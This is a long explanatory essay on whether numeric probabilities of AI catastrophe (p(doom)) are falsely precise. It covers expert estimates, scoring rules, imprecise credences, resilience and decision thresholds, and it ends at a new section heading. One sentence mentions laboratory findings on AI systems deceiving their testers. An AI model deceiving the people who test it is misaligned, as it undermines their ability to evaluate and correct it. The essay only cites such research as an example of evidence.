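# The false-precision objection to numeric probabilities of AI catastrophe

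## The objection and the numbers it is aimed at

People who study or debate the dangers of artificial intelligence often state the chance of an AI catastrophe as a percentage, nicknamed p(doom), short for "probability of doom". "AI catastrophe" here means human extinction or something comparably severe and lasting. Critics raise the false-precision objection, which is that such figures imply an exactness nobody has, on a question that no outcome will settle in time to be useful. False precision means stating an estimate more finely than the evidence, or the ability of the person judging, can support.

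The nickname began as a joke among online rationalists in the late 2000s, according to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* (2026), which argues against using it. L'Express' *La probabilité que l’IA détruise l’humanité* (2026) says that a Boston programmer first used it in 2009 and that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky spread it. The term became widely known in 2023, after researchers signed an open letter about the threat from AI, and returned to the headlines in September 2026.

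### Figures in public use

A post on X by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, prompted the objection in 2026. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) noted that the figure was his own, not Anthropic's, and that he later called the risk from current models low. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on machine learning, told the BBC that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. In the same interview, reported in NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* (2026), he said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

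Hinton's usual figure is 10–20%. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, complained in September that it rested on neither science nor research. According to a Chinese account of the exchange, 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), Hinton answered in October that he was not forecasting anything and wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening. He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over. Heute's *Nobelpreisträger schockt* (2026) reports that he gave the Austrian newspaper *Die Presse* the equivalent figure of an 80–90% chance that humanity survives.

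The journalists Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, collected further estimates that September. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports much lower figures from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of disasters of several sizes.

| Who | Figure | Outcome and period | Stated or collected | Source |
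|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "doom", no date | September 2026 | Scribner |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | above 95% | "doom", no date | September 2026 | Shendruk |
| Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety | above 80% | "doom", no date | September 2026 | Shendruk |
| Elon Musk | about 20% | "doom", no date | September 2026 | Scribner |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome, no date | September 2026 | Scribner |
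| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | extinction within the next few decades | October 2026 | 凤凰网 |
| Evan Hubinger | above 10% | death of all humans within a decade | September 2026 | Financial Express |
| AIRO | under 5% (under 0.5%) | AI kills about a tenth of humanity by 2050 (by 2030) | September 2026 | Harford |
| Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | 0% | extinction, no date | 2026 | Cosmos Institute |

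Most of these are round numbers or ranges, but some have decimals. In June 2025, a blogger who had just debated AI risk in public estimated a 2.76% probability of doom by 2040. The blogger first assigned probabilities to a series of claims that would each rule out a catastrophe, such as 20% for the claim that aligning superintelligent systems is tractable, and combined them into a baseline of 30.63%. The blogger then multiplied this baseline by 0.75 because humanity has survived every earlier prediction of doom, by 0.2 because forecasters with good records give low estimates, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments behave as if they expect to be fine.

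The blogger called these multipliers Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds (the chance for divided by the chance against), not the probability. Applying them to the odds gives 3.8% from the same inputs. Keeping the blogger's method but raising the weight on the forecasters from 0.2 to 0.3 gives 4.1%. The digits after the decimal point therefore carry no information about AI. The blogger said they had believed beforehand that the chance was between 1% and 5%.

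The figures in the table also measure different things. Some speakers mean literal extinction, as Scribner notes, and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population and allows recovery, and existential when humanity could never regain its full potential. AIRO's figure of under 5% is for the death of a tenth of humanity, which would include extinction, so a consistent forecaster can't give extinction a higher probability. Dates matter as much, because more than 10% within ten years is a far stronger claim than more than 10% at some point. Part of the spread between 0% and 99.99% comes from people answering different questions.

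### How the critics put it

The best-known statement of the objection is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). They argue that experts turn vague intuitions and fears into "pseudo-precise numbers", which policymakers then turn back into vague intuitions and fears, so the numbers add only an appearance of rigour. They point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without asking for the evidence, because a probability has no authority of its own.

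Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count past cases of the same kind, but there is no agreed set of such cases for AI catastrophe. The second is to derive the number from a theory. Astronomers can do something like this for large asteroids, even though nobody has recorded a catastrophic strike. Thousands of smaller impacts show how frequency falls as size rises, and data from nuclear tests help to estimate how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. For AI, the unknowns are how the technology develops and how people govern it, and no equation turns those into a probability of extinction. The third is to point to a good record on other questions. They reply that a forecaster with an excellent record on elections would still persuade nobody by announcing an alien landing.

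Their conclusion is narrower than their tone suggests, since they object only to using such forecasts in public policy. They accept them as an academic exercise or as an aid to private decisions, and they largely agree that a person can in principle give a probability to a unique event. But they argue that a government that restricts what people may do, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, owes those people reasons they could accept, and that a number alone isn't enough. They concede that the evidence could improve but don't expect it to.

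The Cosmos Institute essay goes further, arguing that a person who gives AI a 15% chance of wiping out humanity is only reporting how confident they feel, not making a statement about the world. The essay contrasts this with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 calculated from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before they were six. Anyone could repeat his calculation, and the next year's records could prove him wrong. Researchers have findings about AI, such as how often an AI system deceives its testers in the laboratory, but no model connects those findings to extinction in the way that epidemiologists connected hospital admissions to deaths from COVID-19.

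The essay then argues that no outcome would show that an estimate of 30% was wrong, because 30% is compatible with both catastrophe and its absence. But a 30% chance of rain tomorrow is also compatible with both a wet day and a dry one, and weather forecasts can still be tested because the same forecaster issues hundreds of them. The essay concedes that people who forecast elections and ceasefires can be tested in the same way. Its complaint must therefore be that estimates of AI catastrophe aren't part of a similar set of forecasts.

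### How forecasts are scored

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. A forecasting question resolves when an observed outcome settles it, and nobody can score the forecasts until then. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. For example, of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20%, about one in five occurs. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single forecast.

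Single forecasts do receive scores. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it equals −ln(*p*) if the event occurs and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. Lower is better on both. Two people who put AI catastrophe by some date at 15% and at 2% would score as follows.

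| Stated chance | Brier, no catastrophe | Brier, catastrophe | Log, no catastrophe | Log, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.0225 | 0.7225 | 0.163 | 1.897 |
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.9604 | 0.020 | 3.912 |

If no catastrophe occurs, a forecast of 2% beats a forecast of 15% by about 0.02 on the Brier score. If one does occur, the 15% forecast wins by about 0.24, and by more than 2 on the log score, which penalizes confident errors most heavily. A forecast of 0% would then receive an infinite penalty on the log score, which no later forecast could offset.

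Over many questions, these scores favour accuracy. If events of some kind happen with frequency *q* and a forecaster gives each one probability *p*, the average Brier score will be (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term is the same for everybody, so a forecaster can improve only by bringing *p* closer to *q*. Of our two people's forecasts, 2% does better on average when *q* is below 8.5%, the midpoint, and 15% does better when *q* is above it.

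There is no such average for AI catastrophe, because the question comes only once. Even if 15% were exactly right, someone who said 2% would still have an 85% chance of the better score. If the catastrophe were extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Harford makes this point about the method of Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made forecasting a measurable skill. Tetlock tied a prediction to an objective measure, set a deadline and waited, but Harford calls waiting "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans.

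### Granularity, basis and impression

The objection combines three complaints, though critics tend to state it as one. A given number may be open to one of them but not the others.

The granularity charge is that the scale is divided too finely for the judge's ability. A person may sort chances into seven steps between impossible and certain, or into 101. The charge fits the 2.76% very well. Such digits make little difference to accuracy scores. If 2.76% were the right figure, saying 3% instead would worsen the average Brier score by about 0.000006. But Hinton's 10–20%, Amodei's 10–25% and Hubinger's "more than 10%" are already coarse, so the charge has little force against them. Extra digits can also matter more near the ends of the scale. Yampolskiy's decimals greatly strengthen his claim, because moving from 99% to 99.99% raises the odds about a hundredfold, from 99 to 1 to 9,999 to 1.

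The basis charge is that the number rests on too little evidence, and rounding doesn't answer it. "Somewhere between 5% and 25%" is as open to this charge as "15%". This is the main charge in Narayanan and Kapoor. The Cosmos Institute essay supports it by pointing to the spread of opinion, and argues that we would doubt cardiologists who had the same scans and training but put a patient's risk of heart failure at anything from 0.1% to 99%. The comparison is fair up to a point. Wide disagreement, which surveys of experts also find, shows that many of the estimates must be badly wrong if they answer the same question, but it doesn't show which estimates are groundless, or that all of them are.

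The charge that the estimates lack a basis also applies to low numbers. If the evidence is too weak to support 15%, it is also too weak to support "negligible". A reader made roughly this point in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. The essay contains an answer of sorts, which is that the burden of justification falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom because of a high estimate, not on those who leave things alone. This is a claim about political legitimacy, so a person could accept everything the essay says about the evidence and still reject it, for instance because inaction also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it.

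The impression charge is that the audience takes the figure for a measurement. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and thinks the percent sign gives an otherwise wild claim its authority. The Cosmos Institute essay imagines a television viewer who hears a financial strategist give even odds on AI destroying humanity by mid-century and understandably supposes that somebody has estimated how likely this is. Retelling makes the problem worse. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", but Shendruk has him saying "by 2030", and L'Express attributes the 10% to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. Both kept the percentage but changed the date or the speaker. These are anecdotes, and none of the critics measured what an audience believes after hearing such a number.

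Hinton's defence addresses this last charge. He told CNN, in a passage that Scribner quotes, that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", and he offers his 10–20% to convey that the danger is serious. The word "serious" could convey that much, but he also means the number to exclude others, at a coarse scale. He thinks that 1% would be foolish and distances himself from people who say 99%; in news.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* (2026), he places himself between those who deny the risk and the prophets of doom. Excluding other numbers again raises the question of what his is based on.

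Critics often question motives too. Harford and Shendruk both suspect that talk of extinction wins attention for AI companies and draws it away from other harms. They may be right, but this has no bearing on whether the numbers are too precise, because a well-founded estimate could serve the same purpose.

### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the objection runs as follows.

1. People who estimate the chance of AI catastrophe cannot tell chances apart as finely as their numbers do.
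2. Nothing now known about AI supports even a rough number.
3. The public and its officials take a stated number for a measurement and give it more weight than its grounds deserve.
4. A statement in words, or no estimate at all, would serve them better.
5. Therefore people should not state the chance of AI catastrophe as a number, at least where policy depends on it.

Different kinds of evidence bear on each premise. Researchers can test whether people can make fine distinctions by rounding predictions from forecasting tournaments on resolved questions and checking whether accuracy falls. Those questions concern elections, wars and economies, and skill in judging them may not carry over to AI. Probability theory and surveys are both relevant to whether anything supports a number. Probability theory defines what a person commits to by stating a credence, and surveys can show whether experts'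 answers change with the wording of the question. Experiments with readers and decision-makers can show how numbers affect them.

Critics give the least attention to the premise that words would serve better than numbers, though their conclusion depends on it. Without that premise, the granularity charge supports only rounder numbers, the basis charge only wide ranges and published reasons, and the impression charge only a plain label such as "this is a judgement". Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the approach of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence with no probability, and admire its bluntness although they reject its content. The Cosmos Institute essay observes that governments fund pandemic preparedness without a headline figure for the next pandemic. The premise can be tested against experiments on phrases such as "unlikely" and against the experience of intelligence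 agencies, where officials objected to numeric estimates long before anyone spoke of p(doom).

One of the critics' own examples counts against their objection. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite her to show how differently people interpret the same number, and remark that 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimism. But if she had called herself a techno-optimist without giving a number, nobody would have noticed that she and they used the word so differently.

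## Theory: what a single probability commits a person to

Whether current knowledge about AI supports even a rough probability of catastrophe depends on what a person claims by giving one. On the subjective view of probability, someone who puts the chance at 15% is reporting a degree of belief, not a count of past catastrophes, and accepts some rules about how that belief must fit with their other beliefs and their choices.

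### A betting rate

The number is usually given meaning through bets, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains a person's credence in a claim as the rate at which they would be equally happy to take either side of a bet on it. At 15%, one side wins $85 if the catastrophe happens and loses $15 if it doesn't. Both sides have an average gain of zero, because 0.15 × 85 equals 0.85 × 15. The same person would pay up to $15 for a ticket worth $100 if the catastrophe happens.

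The rules of probability then limit what else this person can believe. They must give a 85% chance to there being no catastrophe. If they gave it 90%, they would pay $15 for a ticket on catastrophe and $90 for a ticket against it, spending $105 on a pair that always pays $100. They can't give a catastrophe before 2050 a higher chance than a catastrophe at any time. The rules also fix how far each new piece of evidence should move them, given how likely they thought that evidence was. We can check whether someone follows these rules without knowing whether a catastrophe will happen, so even a forecast that nobody will score can be criticized for inconsistency.

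Literal bets on extinction make no sense, since nobody could collect if it happened. The encyclopedia also describes a looser account, in which a degree of belief is whatever plays the right part in a person's decisions, assertions and reasoning. On that account, someone who gives catastrophe a 15% probability considers it exactly as likely as drawing a black ball from an urn in which 15 of the 100 balls are black. They would also give up as much to avoid the catastrophe as to avoid an equally bad disaster that would happen if a black ball were drawn. The Cosmos Institute essay is therefore right that the figure reports a person's confidence, but the figure also has consequences for what that person should do.

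### Uncertainties without a number

Two economists denied that every uncertainty has such a number. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight used "risk" for chances that people can work out from the structure of a situation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with fires. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group with others. People still make estimates about such situations and act on them, but Knight didn't think those estimates measured anything. John Maynard Keynes similarly wrote of the price of copper in twenty years' time and the obsolescence of a new invention that "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" (quoted in Elga 2010, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*).

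A subjectivist can answer that anyone forced to bet will name a rate. The philosopher Mark Kaplan replied in 1983 that a person who says 0.8 only because they had to say something has no reason for choosing 0.8. He accused those who insist on a number of "advocating false precision", about forty years before the public argument over p(doom).

Many people treat unknown chances differently from known ones, as a problem Daniel Ellsberg devised in 1961 shows. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. But many of the same people would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think blue is more likely. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Both times they picked the bet whose chances they knew,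 which were one in three for the first and two in three for the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some experiments find this pattern less often than people assume, and that it may come from a suspicion that whoever offers the bet has rigged it. Although the pattern doesn't show that these people choose well, it does show that they care about the quality of the evidence behind a chance, which a single number leaves out.

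### Reference classes and models

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has nearly the same structure as Knight's when they ask for past cases or a trustworthy model. A reference class is a set of past cases that forecasters use to estimate the chance of a new one.

Car insurers have a good reference class. They can look at accidents among drivers in the same city and then narrow the set by age or type of car, and their estimate might vary by about 20% depending on the data they choose. It is harder to choose a reference class for political events. In Philip Tetlock's example, a forecaster in 2015 could class a Greek exit from the euro as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For AI catastrophe, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan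 and Kapoor answer that none of these helps predict whether anybody will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a fictional example of a good model, in which Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can do so because he has worked out that the man is searching six plaster busts for a hidden jewel and that everything else about his behaviour is predictable. Researchers have tried to model the arrival of human-level AI by assuming that it needs as much computation as a human brain, and then assuming how much a brain performs. Even if both assumptions held, we would learn nothing from them about loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think expert judgement solves the problem either, because a forecaster who relies on it still needs past cases or a theory, even without having to show them, and because a good track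 record can't reveal errors about rare events.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference-class problem affects every interpretation of probability, not only the one that equates probabilities with frequencies. A driver's chance of an accident changes depending on whether we class her with people in her city, people of her age or owners of her model of car. Any account of probability that offers guidance has to settle which class to use. A subjectivist can avoid the problem by permitting any set of credences that obeys the rules of probability, but then can't explain why anybody should be guided by them.

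If Hájek is right, the lack of a single correct reference class can't disqualify estimates of AI catastrophe, because it would disqualify car insurance as well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and say the two cases differ in degree, but the difference is very large. The choice of class changes the estimate for drivers by a fifth, while it can move the estimate for AI catastrophe across almost the whole scale. No invention has ever wiped out humanity, which suggests a chance close to zero, but nearly every species that has ever lived is now extinct, which suggests a chance close to one over a long enough period. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the forecaster's judgement about which comparisons deserve weight.

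### Probabilities for events that happen once

The blogger Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) defends such judgements. He first argues that words like "unlikely" are too imprecise. Experts might call it very unlikely that people will reach Mars by 2050, but the same phrase describes their chances of reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then. Space agencies might act differently on a 5% chance than on a 25% chance, but "unlikely" covers both.

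Alexander then compares three coins. One is fair, and one has a bias in an unknown direction. The third may be some other process whose outcomes somebody has sorted into "heads" and "tails" without saying how. The chance of heads is 50% in every case, although we know a lot about the first and almost nothing about the third. He concludes that a probability describes the balance between outcomes and is not meant to describe how much anybody knows. Ordinary words work the same way. We answer "no" when somebody asks whether vaccines cause autism, based on dozens of studies, and we also answer "no" when somebody asks whether drinking monkey blood does, though nobody has ever suggested it. The answer doesn't show how much evidence is behind it, but a listener who wants to know can ask.

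Alexander's third argument concerns Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. Suppose they give a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. They would revise that number as news came in, and an oil trader who relied on such numbers would do better over the years than one who added five percentage points to each. Alexander says anyone who still refuses to call this a probability can call it a "shmrobability" and use it the same way. But the argument depends on the team's record on questions that have resolved, so it supports their numbers on AI catastrophe only if their skill extends to that subject.

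Alexander concedes that people should hold estimates about AI more lightly. He claims that somebody who knew nothing should say 50%, and that people who find this absurd must therefore know something, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world. The first claim is doubtful because the 50% depends on dividing the future into two outcomes. If we divide it into extinction, a lasting disaster short of extinction, and neither, the same rule gives each a third and makes catastrophe twice as likely as not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the answers such rules give depend on arbitrary choices about how to describe the situation. The second claim is better. Critics who are sure that 50% is far too high are using evidence to exclude numbers, as forecasters do.

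Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Alexander less than the titles suggest. They object only to using such numbers in public policy, and they cite his case for the numbers with approval. Alexander shows that a person may have a number and may usefully report it, but not that a government may restrict people's freedom based on it.

### Ranges in place of numbers

Alexander is content to give his three coins the same probability. Some philosophers take such cases to show that a single number is the wrong way to represent a belief. They prefer imprecise credences, which use a set or range of probabilities with no value singled out. James Joyce's *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010) is a leading statement of this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with comparing a person's beliefs to a committee. Each member holds exact probabilities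 that the evidence permits, and the person believes only what all the members agree on. The members all say 50% for a coin that has been tossed many times and found fair, but their answers range from 0 to 100% for an untested coin.

Joyce argued in 2005 that when evidence is thin we should refrain from assigning exact probabilities rather than spread them evenly over the possibilities. Someone who treats every possible bias of an untested coin as equally likely, for example, is committed to believing that 100 tosses are exactly as likely to produce 3 heads as 50.

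On this view, evidence can be too unspecific to support a single probability, even for someone with unlimited computing power. Elga, who rejects the view, illustrates it with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag. This evidence doesn't favour a 54% chance that the next item is toothpaste over an 18% chance, and it is natural to answer with a range such as 10–80%. The philosopher Anna Mahtani lists Keynes's 1921 work among the idea's sources. Keynes observed there that new evidence can raise or lower a probability but always adds to what he called the weight of the argument.

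The width of a probability range is not a reliable measure of the weight of evidence behind it. Two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other can leave us with a wide range even though we have plenty of evidence. A range of 1–20% for AI catastrophe could likewise reflect either little evidence or a lot of conflicting evidence.

A range also has to exclude some probabilities if evidence is to change it. Suppose researchers find evidence that is ten times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it is not. This multiplies the odds by ten, so a credence of 1% rises to about 9%, and one of 20% rises to about 71%. But a range from 0 to 100% stays the same, because every number in it is the updated value of some number in the original range. The encyclopedia calls this belief inertia. Someone who really believes that the chance of AI catastrophe could be anything holds a position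 that no evidence short of proof could change.

The ends of a range can be challenged in the same way as the single number it replaces. If 15% is too exact because nothing rules out 14% or 16%, then 10–20% is too exact because nothing rules out 9–21%. Defenders of ranges can answer that the boundaries are themselves vague, or move to sets of ranges, but the same problem arises there. The encyclopedia's practical answer is that we should make our model of belief only as complicated as the task requires, just as a gunner can ignore the moon's gravity but someone predicting the tides can't. This is sensible, but a forecaster can defend a single number on the same grounds.

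### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that perfectly rational people always have exact credences, because no good rule exists for how someone with a range of credences should act. He imagines somebody who cares only about money and knows they will be offered two bets on the same claim, one right after the other, with no new evidence in between.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
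| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | gain $5 | gain $5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 |

If *p* is the person's credence in the claim, bet A is worth 15 − 25*p* dollars on average and bet B is worth 25*p* − 10. A is attractive below 60% and B above 40%, so anybody with a single number will want at least one of them. For somebody whose credence is the range 10–80%, A is worth anything from −$5 to +$12.50, and B anything from −$7.50 to +$10. It seems reasonable to turn down a bet whose average value could be negative, so they may turn down A and then, for the same reason, B. They would then get nothing, though taking both bets would have earned them $5 for certain.

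Elga considers and rejects several ways out. The person could act on the midpoint of the range, 45%, but would then have to value a $100 ticket at exactly $45, which is as precise as the credence they wanted to avoid. They could narrow their range to 60–80% after refusing A, which would require them to accept B. But then, Elga says, a person would have to become more confident of rain just because they had put on a raincoat. Or they could count the two refusals as irrational only in combination, but then whether they may refuse B would depend on whether somebody had once offered them A, even though the money at stake in B is the same either way.

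In reply, Chandler (2014) pointed out in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* that one existing rule for people with ranges does forbid refusing both bets. Elga had already corrected his account of that rule in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong and that a person with a range can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Moss (2014), in *Credal Dilemmas*, thinks our mixed intuitions about such cases count in favour of imprecise credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that ranges could still be the right description of belief even if no rule for action worked.

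In July 2026, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum summarised *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* and used Elga's conclusion to set aside an argument that altruists have no grounds for preferring any action to any other. That argument depends on imprecise credences.

Elga's example shows how using a range can go wrong when someone makes related decisions one at a time, though it does not show that ranges are irrational. A government that puts the chance of AI catastrophe somewhere between 1% and 20% might refuse to pay for a precaution because the risk could be as low as 1%, then refuse to allow a profitable use of AI because the risk could be as high as 20%. Depending on the sums involved, it could end up worse off than if it had agreed to both, whatever the true risk. It can avoid this by working from one figure or by considering the two decisions together.

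### Scoring a range

Ranges also create a problem for scoring. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes 15% expects a worse score from reporting any other number. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2012) that no score consisting of a single number is strictly proper for ranges.

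Simple rules for scoring a range show the difficulty. If judges score a range by its most accurate point, everybody should answer 0–100%. If they score it by its least accurate point, everybody should shrink their range to a single number. If they score the midpoint, 10–20% and 5–25% always earn the same score, so forecasters have no reason to report one rather than the other. The theorem also rules out every other rule that scores a range with a single number.

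In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use the result to argue that Joyce can't both accept imprecise credences and hold, as he does, that the rationality of credences depends on how close they come to the truth. According to *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025), forecasters can't resolve their indecision until the person using the forecasts tells them something about his or her preferences.

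So critics who want forecasters to give ranges are asking them to give up a test that single numbers can pass. This matters for forecasts of elections and wars, but much less for forecasts of AI catastrophe, because nobody will be able to score those in time.

A person who gives a single number may have to choose between several candidates. Suppose they think the risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 30%, depending on which account of AI development is correct. The median is 1%, but the average is about 10%. Probability theory and strictly proper scores both favour the average, though Narayanan and Kapoor note that the median may be closer to what we mean by a person's "true belief". Two people who agree about everything could therefore report figures that differ by a factor of ten, if one gives the median and the other the average. The average also depends almost entirely on the 30% account,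 so somebody who gives 10% may be seriously worried about that one account rather than think the risk is moderate in general.

### Resilience

Two people put the chance of AI catastrophe at 15%. One has followed the research for years, and another day's reading would hardly change her estimate. The other chose the number over dinner, and a day's reading would take him down to 5%. Today they would accept the same bets, but her credence is more resilient, meaning we should expect new evidence to move it less.

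He can't know in advance that he will end up at 5%, because then he should already be at 5%. The rules of probability require his present credence to equal the average of the credences he might reach, weighted by how likely each is. For example, he might have a two-thirds chance of falling to 5% and a one-third chance of rising to 35%, which averages 15%.

People who prefer single numbers can still distinguish Alexander's coins by the resilience of their probabilities. If we start by treating every bias as equally likely, one toss that lands heads raises the probability of heads on the next toss from 50% to about 67% for an untested coin, but only to 50.5% for a coin that has already landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses.

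Lewis (2020) builds on this in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, advising against replacing a best guess of 0.37 with "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely" when you are very unsure of it, because this throws information away. He recommends keeping the 0.37 and adding that an hour's thought might move it up or down by a factor of two, or that its standard error is about 0.1. The man who decided over dinner could say "15%, but a day's reading would probably move me by ten points or more". "Roughly 15%" would leave his listeners unsure whether he meant give or take one point or ten. There is no standard notation for this. The forum post *Wanted: Notation for credal resilience* asks for a compact way to say that an 80% confidence interval runs from 5 to 20, with a 10% chance that another day's work would change either end by more than half.

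Lewis's proposal answers part of the false-precision objection, since nobody who hears both halves of such a statement should mistake the figure for a measurement. It also gives people something to check without waiting to see whether AI destroys humanity, because the man can do his day's reading and see how far his estimate moves. But a credence may stay the same because its owner is stubborn. Its stability also depends on which evidence we have in mind, since an estimate that wouldn't change much after another day with the existing papers might change after ten more years of research.

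### Where spurious digits come from

A figure like 2.8% usually comes from multiplying several probabilities rather than from intuition alone. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that somebody builds very powerful AI by a certain date, a 40% chance that it then pursues harmful aims, a 50% chance that people fail to stop it and a 28% chance that the damage amounts to a catastrophe. The product is 2.8%. The answer should be about 0.9% if every input is 10 points too high, and about 6.8% if every input is 10 points too low.

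| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 points lower | 40% | 30% | 40% | 18% | 0.9% |
| As stated | 50% | 40% | 50% | 28% | 2.8% |
| All 10 points higher | 60% | 50% | 60% | 38% | 6.8% |

Errors in different directions would partly cancel out. But someone who is too pessimistic about one step may well be too pessimistic about all of them, so the full spread is a realistic worry. Keeping the digits while calculating is fine, but it is a mistake to present the answer as though the second digit were informative when the inputs leave even the first uncertain.

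The multiplication is also valid only if the forecaster estimated each figure after the first on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened. If the forecaster judged the four claims separately and doesn't know how they are related, the combined probability could be anywhere from 0% to 28%. It is 0% if the four things never happen together, and 28% if the least likely happens only when the other three do. Multiplying the figures anyway means assuming that the claims are independent.

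### When the number changes the decision

How much this matters depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution would certainly prevent a catastrophe and would cost a hundredth as much as the catastrophe. It is worth taking if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%, so people who say 2% and 15% should both support it, and their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If the precaution costs a twentieth as much as the catastrophe, the threshold is 5%, and they should disagree about whether to take it. The range calculated above, 0.9% to 6.8%, nearly settles the first decision because almost all of it is above 1%, but it leaves the second open because it extends well below 5% as well as above it.

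In general, if a precaution costs *C*, the catastrophe would cost *L*, and the precaution removes a share *r* of the risk, it is worth taking when

*p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*)

The share *r* can matter as much as the probability. If the cheaper precaution would prevent only one catastrophe in five, its threshold rises from 1% to 5%, and the people at 2% and 15% no longer agree about it. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly argued that policymakers need to know what difference an intervention would make, and that p(doom) leaves this unclear. If we were certain to deflect every large asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but we would still need to deflect them. Estimates of AI catastrophe have the same ambiguity. A person who says 2% because they expect governments to act may agree completely with a person who says 15% on the assumption that governments won't.

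The size of *L* causes a different problem. If we count all the people who might ever live as part of the loss, the threshold falls almost to zero and any positive probability justifies almost any precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. They add that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would seem to justify drastic measures, such as halting AI development. They prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. Another commenter asked why such policies shouldn't also have to make sense if the risk is high.

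Resilience affects whether to decide now or investigate first. Suppose a precaution costs 10 units and would prevent a catastrophe that would cost 100, so it is worth taking above a probability of 10%. Both people at 15% should take it if they have to choose today. If waiting a day does no harm, the man who expects to move to 5% or 35% should investigate first. He has a two-thirds chance of moving to 5%, in which case he will skip the precaution and face an expected loss of 5 units. Otherwise he will take it and lose 10. His expected loss from waiting is therefore about 6.7 units, a third less than if he took the precaution today. The woman whose estimate wouldn't move gains nothing by waiting.

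## Experiments on how readers understand words and numbers

Someone who refuses to give AI catastrophe a percentage can still call it unlikely, possible or a serious danger. Psychologists call such phrases verbal probabilities and have studied them since the 1940s. Their experiments are relevant to the critics' assumption that words would serve the public better than numbers.

### How much meanings vary

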